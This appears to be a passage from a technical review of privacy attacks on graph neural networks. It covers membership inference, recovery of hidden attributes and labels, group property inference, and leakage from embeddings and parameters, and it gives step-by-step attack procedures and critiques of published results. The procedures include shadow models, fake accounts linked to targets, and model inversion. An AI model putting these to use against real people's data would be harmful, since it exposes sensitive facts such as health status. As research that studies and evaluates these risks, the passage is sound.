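Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a person's record was in a model's training data. That fact may itself be sensitive, for example if the model was trained on a hospital's patients. In tests where half the nodes were in the training data, attacks on GNNs have typically classified between 55% and 80% of nodes correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on how the developers chose the training data and which links the attacker includes in each query.

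### Confidence as a clue

Training raises the probability a model gives to the correct label of each training node, so the probability of its top label tends to be higher for those nodes than for new ones. Suppose a clinic's model typically gives its top label a probability of 0.95 for patients in its training data and 0.8 for other people. An attacker who sees 0.96 for a colleague has some reason to think the colleague is a patient.

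The attacker first has to know what level of confidence is normal for this model, and can estimate it by training a similar one, called a shadow model. He, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, use this procedure:

1. Take a separate graph with known labels and split its nodes at random into two halves, dropping the links between the halves.
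2. Train the shadow model on one half.
3. Query the shadow model about every node in both halves. Keep the two highest probabilities from each prediction vector and note which half the node came from.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the two halves apart from these numbers.
5. Query the target model about the person of interest, and give its two highest probabilities to the network.

The separate graph doesn't have to resemble the target model's graph. The attack on a model trained on Cora was right for 76.7% of nodes when the shadow model used other papers from Cora, 77.5% when it used CiteSeer, and 74.3% when it used the LastFM graph of music listeners. The method probably transfers well because the two highest probabilities measure confidence the same way on any graph, regardless of how many labels it has.

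### What is different about a graph

He, Wen and colleagues call membership inference trivial against a transductive model, because any answer about a person shows that the person is in its graph. They and the other researchers discussed here therefore study inductive models.

Even with an inductive model, someone outside the training data may have friends who were in it, and including those friends in a query may make the model unusually confident about that person. The attacker can avoid this by sending only the person's features, but then loses any information from the neighbourhood.

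He, Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of query on three citation graphs and LastFM. The table gives the percentage of nodes their attacks on GraphSAGE classified correctly. Half the nodes were in the training data, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Graph | Node alone | Node with neighbours up to two links away | Both queries combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.4 | 67.1 | 76.7 |
| CiteSeer | 79.1 | 70.0 | 80.1 |
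| Cora-full (19,793 papers) | 75.4 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| LastFM | 68.6 | 63.7 | 68.7 |

Sending the node alone worked better on every graph than sending it with its neighbours, although the model predicts labels less accurately without them. The two queries found similar shares of the true members, but including neighbours produced more false positives, probably because many non-members had members nearby. LastFM, the only graph of people, had the lowest scores.

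These figures have one advantage over most results on link inference, which is that the researchers chose the training nodes at random. Nobody could have guessed membership from a profile, so anything an attack scores above 50% must come from the model's answers.

Nodes with fewer links were easier to identify as training data. On Cora, the AUC for queries about the node alone was 0.849 for the quarter of papers with the fewest links and 0.775 for the quarter with the most. A node's own features have less weight in training when it has many neighbours. Nodes that resemble their neighbours were also easier to identify. On CiteSeer, the AUC of the neighbourhood attack rose from 0.657 for the least similar group to 0.829 for the most similar.

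### How the choice of training nodes can flatter an attack

Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021) tested a similar attack slightly earlier in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, using five graphs whose nodes are papers, images or posts. In one setting, the attacker has the whole graph but doesn't know which part the developers trained on. In the other, no links join the training nodes to the rest.

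In the whole-graph setting, the attack on a GCN had an AUC of 0.81 on Cora, 0.88 on CiteSeer, 0.68 on PubMed and 0.82 on Flickr. Olatunji and colleagues measured these figures after adding noise to the models' outputs, though too little to change any predicted label. Graph attention networks were the hardest to attack. When there were no links between the two groups, attacks on graph attention networks and GraphSAGE did little better than guessing on PubMed, Flickr and Reddit.

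Later work suggests that part of this success came from how the researchers picked the nodes. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*, Conti, Picek and colleagues (2022) point out that Olatunji and colleagues used equal numbers of training nodes for each label but drew the test nodes at random. A paper on a rare topic is then more likely to be a training node, and an attack can exploit this without detecting anything the model has memorised. When Conti and colleagues tested an attention network on the citation graph DBLP, attack accuracy was 66.4% with this sampling and 59.4% when the test nodes were also balanced by label.

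They also reran four earlier attacks with equal numbers throughout. Against a GCN trained on PubMed, all four scored between 50.4% and 50.7%, barely better than guessing. On a version of Cora, the same attacks scored between 63% and 69%.

### When the model returns only a label

A service can hide the probabilities and return only the predicted label. When He, Wen and colleagues gave their attack only the labels on Cora-full, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 53.7%. Conti and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover some of the lost information by asking many slightly different questions about the same person.

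In this attack, the attacker knows the person's true label and direct neighbours. The attacker sets some of the person's features to extreme values, removes the links to neighbours one at a time, and records after each removal whether the model still predicts the right labels for the person and the neighbours. The attacker then uses a network trained on a shadow model's outputs to predict from these results whether the person was in the training data. The accuracy of the predictions for the neighbours was among the most useful clues.

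In the main tests, across four citation graphs and four kinds of GNN, this attack was right for 55.7% to 61.3% of nodes. It beat the earlier attacks on most models even though those attacks had access to the model's output probabilities, but it also used many more queries and each node's true label.

An attacker who can tolerate few mistakes identifies far fewer training nodes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 2.6% to 6.5% of them. If one person in 100 were in the training data, only about one in 16 of the people the attack named would actually be in it, even at the 6.5% rate.

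### Which people and which links

Khosla argues that these experiments leave out two things that matter in practice: how the developers built the training graph, and which links the attacker can supply. The study defines a node's record as

z(v) = (features of v, label of v, neighbourhood of v, features of that neighbourhood)

where the neighbourhood reaches as many links as the model has layers. The same person can therefore have one record in training and a different one in the attacker's query.

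Khosla trained two-layer models on 10% or 50% of the nodes in Cora, PubMed and Chameleon, a graph of 2,277 Wikipedia articles in which linked articles usually have different labels. There were two ways of choosing the nodes:

- Random sampling gives every node the same chance and keeps the links between the chosen nodes. With 10% of Cora, this leaves an average of 0.32 links per paper, so at least two-thirds of the papers have none.
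- Snowball sampling starts from ten random nodes for each label, adds up to three neighbours of each, then up to three neighbours of those, and so on. With 10% of Cora, it leaves 1.68 links per paper. Contact tracing for an infectious disease builds a graph in much the same way.

The attack trains a small network on the true membership of between 10% and 80% of the nodes, together with the target model's prediction and its error on each node's label, without using a shadow model. Few real attackers would know this much. Khosla aimed to measure how sampling and links affect the leakage, so the absolute scores matter less.

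Each score is a membership advantage, the largest difference between the true and false positive rates across all cut-offs. Guessing gives about 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. If half the nodes are members, an advantage of 0.3 corresponds to 65% accuracy.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy gap and then the membership advantage for a GCN trained on half the nodes, with an attacker who knows the membership of 10%. The accuracy gap is the drop in accuracy from training nodes to other nodes, as a percentage of the accuracy on training nodes.

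| Graph and sampling | Links within each group, none between them | All links | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 19.9%, 0.27 | 8.3%, 0.08 | 24.1%, 0.24 |
| Cora, snowball | 27.4%, 0.38 | 16.7%, 0.29 | 27.7%, 0.27 |
| PubMed, random | 2.6%, 0.03 | 0.9%, 0.01 | 3.0%, 0.02 |
| PubMed, snowball | 3.9%, 0.16 | 1.9%, 0.26 | 1.9%, 0.04 |

Snowball sampling increased the leak in every comparison here and in most of the others. One exception was a GCN trained on 10% of Cora, where random sampling leaked more if the query kept the two groups apart. Khosla attributes the effect of snowball sampling to its dense coverage of a few regions of the graph, which makes the model behave differently there than elsewhere.

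Snowball sampling also favours well-connected nodes, because it has more ways to reach them. An attacker who knows this can make a reasonable guess about whether someone's record was used in training from their number of links, before querying the model. Some of the 0.26 on PubMed may also come from the number of links, since predictions that use all the links can reflect how well connected a node is. An attack that uses only each node's number of links could test this.

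The effect of links depends on what the attacker can realistically send. On Cora, the attack did best when the query kept the links among members and the links among non-members, but left out those between the two groups. An attacker could hardly prepare such a query without already knowing who the members are. The setup is more realistic when the two groups are already separate, for example if a company keeps its training graph apart from the graph of its new customers.

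An attacker who has the whole graph can include all the links in a query or none. With random sampling on Cora, the attack works better without links (0.24 against 0.08), which agrees with He, Wen and colleagues' result. With snowball sampling, including all the links works slightly better on Cora and much better on PubMed. An operator who tests only one kind of query could therefore miss most of the leak.

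The attacker's advantage also depends on the model's design. With random samples of 10% of Cora, switching from separate groups to the full set of links cut the advantage from 0.76 to 0.24 against a GCN, but only from 0.66 to 0.59 against GraphSAGE. Khosla suggests that GraphSAGE keeps more of each node's own signal because it handles a node's values separately from its neighbours' instead of averaging them together.

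Small training sets were also riskier. With random sampling and no links in the query, the advantage against a GCN on Cora was 0.63 when the developers trained on 10% of the papers and 0.24 when they trained on half. A real study usually covers a small part of the population, so it may be closer to the 10% case.

### Does a smaller accuracy gap mean less leakage?

Developers often treat the accuracy gap as a warning sign for membership leaks, because a large gap suggests overfitting. He, Wen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the gap and the attack's success across their graphs and models. With neighbourhood queries to GraphSAGE, for example, the gap was 16 percentage points on LastFM, and the attack was right for 63.7% of nodes. On CiteSeer, the gap was 26 points, and the attack was right for 70.0%.

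Olatunji and colleagues found the opposite. When they deliberately overfitted models on Flickr, attacks on three of the four kinds of GNN became less successful. The overfitted GCN classified 70% of its training nodes correctly and only 13% of the others, but it was highly confident about most nodes in both groups. Since the attack relied on differences in confidence, the model's confident wrong answers about new nodes made them hard to distinguish from training nodes. Conti and colleagues found that overfitting raised their attack's accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

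Khosla's results show that the gap can be misleading even when the trained model stays the same and only the query changes. For snowball samples of PubMed, the gap was 1.9% both with all the links and with none, but the advantage was 0.26 in one case and 0.04 in the other. Moving from separate groups to all links halved the gap but increased the leak.

On Chameleon, supplying all the links reduced both the accuracy gap and the membership leak, but mainly by making the model less accurate on its training nodes. With random samples of 10%, a GCN's accuracy on those nodes fell from 95% to 57%, while its accuracy on other nodes rose only from 37% to 40%. The gap is still worth measuring, but a small gap doesn't show that membership is private.

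### A different starting chance for each person

Researchers often use membership attacks to check differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a model's output. The usual calculation assumes that members and non-members are interchangeable, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change anyone else's record.

Khosla proves that this can fail in an inductive graph. Suppose the developers train on Ana and her friend Ben, so Ben's record includes Ana. If they replace Ana with Dee, who has no friends, Ben's record no longer includes anyone else, even though his own data is the same. Under snowball sampling, replacing one person can also change who else gets into the sample. How the developers built the graph can therefore reveal membership even if the training itself is private.

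Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, respond by treating the sampling as part of the system. Each node i has its own prior, the probability γᵢ that the sampling method picks it. The attacker updates this after seeing the model's output w:

odds of membership after seeing w = γᵢ/(1 − γᵢ) × fᵢ(w | in)/fᵢ(w | out)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the output is if the person was in the training data than if not. Suppose it is 20 for two people, one with a 50% chance of selection and the other with a 1% chance. The attacker can be 95% sure that the first person was in the data, but only 17% sure about the second. An average over a test with equal numbers of members and non-members does not show this difference.

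Bayesian Membership Privacy requires that, for every person and every possible model output, the odds that the person was in the training data stay between e^(−ε_L) and e^(ε_R). The two limits are separate because being in the data may be more sensitive than being left out, or less. No training method can make ε_R lower than the log of the highest prior odds. If the sampling method picks someone 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 even if the model outputs pure noise.

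To estimate these limits, Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 shadow models for each experimental set-up, each on a new sample from Cora or CiteSeer. For each node, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This lets the attacker judge each node separately, whereas the earlier attacks applied one rule to all nodes.

For a GCN trained on snowball samples of a quarter of Cora, the estimated limit on the likelihood ratio alone was ε = 11, or about 60,000 to 1. With the priors included, ε_R was about 6.1, or odds of roughly 450 to 1. The nodes with the strongest signals tended to have low priors, so an attacker would start with good reason to doubt that those nodes were in the data. Still, at odds of 450 to 1, an attacker could be nearly certain about the most exposed paper, a risk that is hidden by an average accuracy of 60% or 70%.

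The larger estimate, made without priors, deserves some caution because it seems to partly reflect how rarely some nodes were sampled. A node that is seldom sampled appears in few of the 1,000 models, which leaves little evidence about how its presence changes them. This estimate also stayed between 11 and 13 in every snowball experiment on both graphs, even when the researchers added noise to the model or withheld the links. The estimates with priors varied more and don't support a simple rule about sampling, since snowball samples appeared less private than random ones on Cora but slightly more private on CiteSeer.

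### When membership is a secret

Revealing that someone's record was used in training can harm them, depending on why the developers selected that person. Olatunji and colleagues give the example of a GNN trained on the friendships among COVID-19 patients. Being in its training data reveals that a person had COVID-19, just as being in the training data of a clinic's model built only from HIV patients reveals that a person has HIV. In Yıldırım and Khosla's example, a social network trains a model on users whom it has privately flagged as vulnerable to mental-health problems. The attacker may already know everyone's age and friends, but could learn from the model who was flagged.

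Being absent from the training data can be just as revealing as being in it. If a company trains a model on employees it has shortlisted for leadership, an attacker who shows that someone wasn't in the data learns that the company did not shortlist that person.

An attacker learns much less from membership when the training data is drawn from all of a service's users. Finding out that a person's record helped train a friend recommender may show only that the person has an account, which is often public. If the developers trained on a random sample of users, the attacker learns only one more thing, that the person was randomly selected. Knowing that someone is a member could still help an attacker recover other facts from the training data.

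The sensitive cases are also harder to measure fairly. If investigators find patients through contact tracing, a patient's friends are more likely than strangers to be in the data, so an attacker who knows the friendships can make that guess without the model. Selecting people at random avoids this problem, but then being in the data reveals nothing sensitive about them. None of these studies trained a model on people selected for a sensitive reason and then compared the attack with guesses based on friendships alone.

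## Can hidden attributes or labels be recovered?

Even when it is no secret that someone is in a graph, the graph's owner may hold facts about them that outsiders aren't supposed to see. One public graph, Credit, covers 30,000 credit card users, and researchers train models on it to predict who will default. An attacker might want to learn:

- a hidden feature of one person, such as their age, which is one of the model's inputs
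- a person's label, in this case whether they default, which is the model's output
- a property of a group, such as whether the training data contains more young people than old

Researchers don't always distinguish between inferring hidden features and inferring group properties. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines attribute inference as inferring the properties of a training dataset, and its examples range from a user's gender to the bonds in a molecule. Attackers who query a GNN for hidden features have usually done little better than guessing from the data. Attacks on group properties have worked much better, though mostly for attackers who already hold part of the training graph.

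### Filling in a missing feature

A model tends to be more confident about a record when all its values are right. An attacker can therefore fill in a blank, query the model, and see how confident it is. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, tested an attack of this kind:

1. Give each blank a random value, then repeatedly replace it with a mix of the neighbours' values, restoring any known values after each round. This is called feature propagation. If the feature is a yes or no, round the result to 1 or 0.
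2. Query the model about everyone, with the blanks filled in.
3. Score the model's confidence in each person's prediction by subtracting the average of the other probabilities from the highest one. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.55, and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) scores 0.1.
4. If the highest score passes a threshold, accept the guess for that person. If not, lower the threshold by 5%.
5. Start again with the remaining people until no blanks are left.

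The attacker tried to fill in missing feature values for 100 nodes from the training set of a two-layer GCN. The hidden feature was age on Credit and gender on a graph of Facebook users. The other main tests used LastFM, Cora and PubMed. The attacker knew none of the hidden values in some tests and half of them in others. To see what the queries added, the researchers also ran feature propagation without the model. They also tested random values with and without queries.

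For yes-or-no features, an attacker who knew none of the values did up to 4% worse with the model than without it. Random values did as well as the attacks that queried the model. When the attacker knew half the values, querying the model improved on propagation alone by 21% on Cora. However, the paper's conclusion gives the same 21% as the benefit of knowing half the values, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes. Another attack, which used a shadow dataset, did no better than guessing on any graph.

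Olatunji and colleagues conclude that black-box access generally reveals no more than ordinary methods for estimating missing values. Their results for numerical features fit this conclusion less well. On PubMed, propagation combined with model queries had the lowest error in every setting, and on LastFM, random values combined with model queries did best. But neither result involves an obviously private fact. PubMed's features describe the words in medical papers, and this version of LastFM has 128 numbers per user, which probably summarize the thousands of artists in the original data.

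The failures on yes-or-no features may be partly due to the attack's design. Step 4 compares the model's confidence in different people, but comparing the two possible answers for the same person would be more useful. If the model is confident about Eva both when she is listed as young and when she is listed as old, the attack will probably accept whichever guess it tries first. According to *Taipan*, attacks on ordinary tables of data query the model with every possible value for one person and keep the value that makes it most confident. Some also use the person's true label to rule out values that lead to a wrong prediction, which Olatunji and colleagues' main attack doesn't do.

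Propagation also had few links to use. A random set of 100 papers from Cora has only about seven citations among them. A random set of 100 people from the Facebook graph has about 50 friendships, which may be why Facebook was the only graph with yes-or-no features where the true links helped. On the others, the attacker did better by ignoring the true links and connecting nodes with similar features. An attacker who knew all of someone's friends, and those friends' values for the hidden attribute, could recover much more with propagation.

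These tests also leave out the most direct way for a feature to leak. In them, the attacker supplies the features, so a hidden value can affect the model's output only through what the model learned in training. If a service instead accepts a user's ID and looks up the features itself, the hidden value is part of the calculation. In the four-person graph, for example, an attacker who knows the friendships and sees 0.167 for Cal instead of 0 can tell that Ana's feature is 1.

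### A leak from the model, or a pattern in the data?

An attack can succeed even when the model reveals nothing from the target's own record. In an additional experiment on Texas hospital records, Olatunji and colleagues found that querying the model helped the attack when the patients came from a different mix of hospitals than the training data. The best attack was right about 66% of the time. But the researchers drew these patients from all the hospitals instead of from the training set, so most of what the model revealed about them probably came from other people's records.

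*Taipan* describes an attack that requires no target model and no queries to the target graph's owner. The attacker has the links and non-sensitive features of the target graph, plus an auxiliary graph that also includes the sensitive attributes. The attacker trains GNNs on the auxiliary graph to predict several of these attributes together, with related attributes sharing parts of the network. The attacker then applies the trained GNNs to the target graph, treats the most confident predictions as if they were true, and uses them to adjust a small number of parameters.

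The main test on people uses two regional parts of the Slovak social network Pokec, called Pokec-n and Pokec-z. The attacker tries to infer each user's region, gender and age group. The table gives results with GraphSAGE as the attacker's GNN. "All correct" is the share of people for whom the attacker inferred every hidden attribute correctly. The separate models are ordinary GNNs, each trained on one attribute, and the random guesses are weighted by how common each value is.

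| Auxiliary graph → target | Average AUC, *Taipan* | Average AUC, separate models | All correct, *Taipan* | All correct, separate models | All correct, random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Pokec-n → other half | 0.772 | 0.818 | 56.7% | 48.7% | 21.7% |
| Half of Pokec-z → other half | 0.805 | 0.826 | 56.3% | 49.2% | 18.4% |
| Pokec-n → Pokec-z | 0.658 | 0.730 | 34.9% | 37.4% | 18.9% |
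| Credit → German | 0.519 | 0.507 | 33.0% | 38.6% | 35.0% |

The attacker can infer a lot when the two graphs are halves of the same network. *Taipan*'s more elaborate method mainly helps to get every attribute right for the same person, since separate models had a higher average AUC. The attack is considerably weaker when it moves to another region, and there the separate models did better on both measures. Between Credit and German, a graph of bank clients, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.54 with all three types of GNN. This is barely better than guessing, although the paper describes the attack as still effective.

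*Taipan* never queries a model, so its success can't show that any model leaks. Its results are a baseline for attacks on models to beat. On Pokec-z, it gets all three attributes right for about 56% of users if the attacker already has half of the graph with its sensitive attributes, but for only about 37% if the attacker has just Pokec-n.

Neither study ran a more direct test, which would be to train two models on data that differ only in one person's hidden value and check whether the attacker can tell the models apart. Correlations in everyone else's data would be the same for both models, so any success would have to come from that person's record.

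The distinction also affects what a defence can achieve. *Taipan* still had an average AUC of 0.744 on Pokec-z after the researchers replaced the target graph with a synthetic version under node-level differential privacy with a strict privacy budget of 0.1. This result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy limits what one person's record adds to a release but doesn't hide a pattern that thousands of other records share.

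### Finding out a label

An attacker who can query a model about someone can infer their label just by reading the model's prediction, which will be right about as often as the model's predictions are in general. If the prediction reveals anything about the labels used in training, the model should be more accurate for the people whose labels it was trained on than for other people.

The accuracies that Olatunji and colleagues report give a rough check on whether their target models memorised training labels. On Cora, the GCN was right about 95% of the training papers but only 78% of the test papers, so it had retained something about the training labels. The graphs of people showed no such gap, with training and test accuracies of 98% and 98% on Facebook, 78% and 77% on Credit, and 80% and 85% on LastFM. The model could still have memorised the labels of a few people without this showing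 in the averages.

If the attacker can't query the model about the target but knows the labels of the target's friends, the simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose each friend has a 70% chance of sharing the target's yes-or-no label, independently of the others. The vote is then right 78% of the time with three friends and 84% with five. Real friends are seldom independent, because they often know each other and resemble the target for similar reasons, so extra friends usually improve accuracy by less than this.

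Predicting a person's label from a vote of their friends' labels depends entirely on homophily, the tendency of friends to share labels. It should work well for nationality on LastFM, but for explicit content on Twitch it would probably do little better than always guessing the more common label. An attacker who doesn't know the friends' labels could query the model for each friend and take a vote on its predictions, and only this version depends on the model.

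The infiltration method of Meng, Bai and colleagues works for an attacker who can see predictions only for their own accounts. The attacker creates an account with an empty profile, links it to the target, and gets the model's prediction for it. Because the new account has no features, its prediction depends almost entirely on the target and the target's friends.

In the four-person graph, suppose the attacker again links the empty account Zed to Ana. After two layers of averaging, Zed's value is 0.417, the same as Ana's before he arrived. If the attacker links him to Dee instead, his value is 0. The attacker can therefore tell, without seeing a prediction for either Ana or Dee, that the model rates Ana as much more likely than Dee to be a "yes".

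But Zed picks up the model's prediction about Ana, which may be wrong. A study of this attack therefore has to specify whether success means finding the person's true label or only the label the model predicts. On Instagram, for example, an attacker could copy the predictions of the GCN in the 2026 audit perfectly and still be wrong about more than a third of people. With two layers, Ben's data also reaches Zed through Ana, so the attack's result depends partly on the target's friends. Their data helps the attacker if they are similar to the target and misleads the attacker if they aren't.

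### Properties of a group

Some attackers want to learn about the make-up of the training data, not about any individual in it. In *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Wang and Wang (2022) studied properties of nodes, such as whether a social network has more men than women, and properties of links, such as whether there are more friendships between people of the same gender than between people of different genders. A link property could reveal how divided a network is by gender or race, even if the attacker can't identify any individual friendship.

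In the black-box version, the attacker:

1. draws many smaller graphs from data they already have, some with the property and some without
2. trains a shadow GNN on each one
3. joins all of a shadow GNN's prediction vectors into one long list, and notes whether its graph had the property
4. trains a classifier to recognise the property from these lists
5. applies the classifier to the target model's predictions for its own training graph

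Wang and Wang tested this on Pokec, Facebook and PubMed, using equal numbers of graphs with and without the property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For an attacker with about a fifth of the training graph, they report accuracies of 90% to 100% for node properties and 72% to 92% for link properties. Giving the attacker the model's internal values as well made little difference. The lowest accuracy with either kind of access was 62%.

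Attackers with no part of the training graph did much worse. When they used Facebook data to infer the gender balance of Pokec, they were right at most 66% of the time. When they used Pokec data, their accuracy reached 72% against PubMed but only 60% against Facebook, even though Pokec and Facebook are both social networks.

The lower figures are probably a better guide to what the model reveals. To build the classifier, the attacker has to know the gender of everyone in their part of the graph. If that part were a random fifth of Pokec, it would contain about 9,000 people, and counting the men would give the overall share to within about one percentage point. The attacker would need the model only if their part of the graph was unrepresentative, for example if it came from a single city. The study's three main baselines all use the model's outputs, so none of them tests how well the attacker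 could do without the model. Wang and Wang also assume that the shadow models have the same design and parameters as the target, which favors an attacker who is supposed to see only the target's outputs.

Still, the attacks beat a baseline that inferred each person's gender from the model and then counted. A group property can leak even when the model reveals very little about each member. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.80 for men and 0.78 for women, and typically varies by 0.1 from person to person. The model's confidence for one person is then almost useless for guessing their gender. But averaging over 10,000 people shrinks the random variation to about 0.001. A graph that is 75% men would average 0.795 and one that is 25% men would average 0.785, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

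Wang and Wang did find that the models behaved differently across groups. On Facebook, accuracy for men and women differed by up to 13 percentage points. Leaving gender out of the training data wouldn't necessarily prevent the leak, because other features can stand in for it. Gender correlated with height on Pokec (0.81) and with year of education on Facebook (0.92).

The attack is least reliable when the groups are nearly equal. On Facebook, accuracy was at most 60% when there were as many men as women, and reached as high as 100% when one group was three times the size of the other. An attacker could detect a large imbalance but would struggle to tell which group is larger when the split is nearly even. More complex models were also harder to attack. The attack did little better than guessing against an eight-layer graph attention network trained on Pokec.

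## How much more leaks when embeddings, explanations or parameters are shared?

Organisations often release more than a GNN's predictions, and the extra material can make links much easier to infer. Explanations help attackers most. On Cora, an attacker who compares the explanations for two papers can separate linked from unlinked pairs with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.80 for comparing the papers' own features. Access to a model's parameters has helped less. Results for embeddings and synthetic graphs are harder to interpret, partly because some studies count a rebuilt graph as a success even when it doesn't show who is linked to whom.

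There are ordinary reasons to release each of these:

- An embedding summarises a node or a whole graph as numbers, which other teams can reuse for new tasks without the original data. Facebook, Amazon and Tencent have published ready-made embeddings, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*.
- An explanation shows which features or neighbours mattered most to a prediction. Companies provide explanations to build trust and to meet rules on automated decisions.
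- Parameters have to leave the company if its model runs on customers' own devices. Participants in federated training usually see them too.
- Synthetic graphs come from a generator, a model that learns from real graphs to produce new ones like them. An owner can share these in place of the real data.

### The right shape or the right pairs

A rebuilt graph can have exactly the same shape as the original even if every friendship in it is wrong. In the four-person graph, Ben is friends with Ana and Cal, and Dee has no friends. Suppose an attacker's version makes Dee the friend of Ana and Cal and leaves Ben with none. Both graphs have two friendships, one person with two friends and one with none, so all their overall statistics agree, but neither friendship in the attacker's version is real. There are 12 ways to assign the four names to this shape, and only one matches the original graph.

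A rebuilt graph directly exposes a friendship only if it links the right two identified people. A copy without names can also be dangerous if most of its links are right, because an attacker might match it to a network with known names, as Narayanan and Shmatikov did with Twitter and Flickr. A copy that only shares the original graph's statistics isn't accurate enough for this attack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues mostly recover shape. Their attacker sees a single embedding of 192 numbers that summarises a whole graph, holds other graphs from a similar source, and can query the embedding model about them. They tested three attacks on collections of molecules and proteins:

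- Inferring properties. On the protein collection DD, the attacker could tell whether a graph's number of nodes was in the lower or upper half of the range 90% of the time. Guessing from the average of the attacker's own graphs was right 54% of the time.
- Recognising a fragment. The attacker already has a large piece of a graph and wants to know whether it came from the target. The AUC reached 0.98 on DD for pieces with 80% of the nodes. This can reveal that a secret molecule contains a known structure, but the attacker already knows the links in the piece.
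- Rebuilding the graph. The attacker trains a network to turn embeddings back into tables of links. On AIDS, where molecules average 16 atoms, the rebuilt graphs scored 0.875 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match.

Some of the rebuilding results are weaker than they sound. On the AIDS dataset of molecules, the rebuilt graphs scored 0.999 out of 1 for matching the originals on how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, but almost any molecule would match on this because molecules rarely contain triangles. The method's time and memory needs also grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes, which limits it to graphs with tens of nodes.

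### Embeddings of individual nodes

Node embeddings can expose links between particular pairs of nodes, provided the attacker knows which node each embedding belongs to. The experiments don't consistently show that embeddings reveal more than prediction vectors, even though embeddings usually contain many more numbers.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) assumes that the attacker also knows the links in a separate part of the same graph and uses that part to train a model that predicts links from embeddings. The attack's AUC was 0.65 on Cora and CiteSeer and 0.94 on PubMed. With predictions alone, He and colleagues had reached 0.929 on Cora, 0.959 on CiteSeer and 0.874 on PubMed, though in a different test.

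Duddu and colleagues also report the attacker's accuracy at judging whether two nodes were linked: 91% on Cora, 93% on CiteSeer and 57% on PubMed. This reverses the ranking by AUC. If half the test pairs were linked, 91% accuracy would require an AUC of at least 0.81, so the reported accuracies and AUCs couldn't come from the same scores. If most pairs were unlinked, an attack could reach 91% mostly by answering "not linked", so the AUCs are a safer guide.

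Results for membership inference were mixed too. On PubMed, attacks on embeddings beat guessing by 20 to 36 percentage points, compared with 11 points for an attack on predictions. On Cora, the embedding attacks beat guessing by only 4 to 7 points, compared with 28 for the prediction attack. The embedding attacks require the attacker to know a few members in advance. They were tested on four kinds of GNN, while the prediction attack was tested only on GraphSAGE.

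Embeddings can also reveal profile facts that were not used to make them. Duddu and colleagues used node2vec, which builds embeddings from random walks along the links, on the LastFM graph. An attacker who knew the locations of 30% of users could infer the others' locations, among 18 possibilities, with an F1 score of up to 0.83. Gender was harder to infer on the Facebook friendship graph, where the score was at most 0.61. The location attack probably worked because users tend to link to others in the same place (homophily), and the embeddings show which users have similar connections.

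Wang and Wang (2023), in *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, found that links leaked more clearly from embeddings made by models trained without labels. They describe social apps that pool their users' embeddings. If people sign in to several apps with the same Google account, each company can tell whose embeddings it has received and try to infer friendships on the other apps.

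Their simplest attack measures the similarity of two embeddings in three ways, sorts all pairs into two clusters, and treats the pairs in the more similar cluster as linked. It classified 62% to 93% of pairs correctly across five graphs. A stronger version uses a shadow dataset, and the table gives the share of links it found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Embedding method | What it learns from | Cora | LastFM |
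|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | Direct links only | 99% | 43% |
| node2vec | Random walks that favour some routes | 24% | 24% |
| DeepWalk | Ordinary random walks | 16% | 18% |
| Graph autoencoder | A GNN trained to reproduce the links | 16% | 12% |

LINE gives linked nodes similar embeddings, so its output is close to a compressed list of links. Wang and Wang found that embeddings were harder to attack when they also reflected connections two steps away, and easier to attack when they had more dimensions. An attack trained on CiteSeer and used against LINE embeddings of Cora was right for about 95% of node pairs, so the attacker doesn't need data from the target graph for training.

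About one pair in 1,000 is linked on LastFM, so if the attacker searched every pair, only about one in 25 of the pairs they marked would actually be linked, even against LINE. None of the four methods predicts labels, so the study can't show how much more leaks when embeddings are shared as well as the same model's predictions. In *GCL-Leak* (2024), Wang and Wang later extended link inference to contrastive learning, which trains embeddings to stay the same when some of the graph's links change.

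### Parameters

An attacker who has a model's parameters can try different sets of links and see which fits best. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes this as a search for a table of links that fits something the attacker can observe and also looks like a realistic graph. The best-known version is GraphMI, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, designed for an attacker who has the parameters and every node's features and label, but no links. It works as follows:

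1. Start with no links. Treat each possible link as a number between 0 and 1, so that it can change gradually.
2. Run the model on this candidate graph and calculate the loss given below.
3. Work out how a small change to each possible link would affect the loss. Adjust all the links to lower it, keeping every number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Use the model's own parameters to calculate an embedding for each node in the resulting graph, and turn the similarity of each pair's embeddings into a probability that they are linked.
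6. Draw the final links at random using these probabilities.

The loss has three parts:

loss = L + α · ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ)² + β · ‖A‖

- L is the model's error in predicting the known labels from the candidate graph A.
- The middle part penalises links between nodes with different features. xᵢ is node i's list of features and dᵢ is its number of links. The sum covers all pairs.
- ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, favours graphs with few links.
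- α and β set how much the last two parts count.

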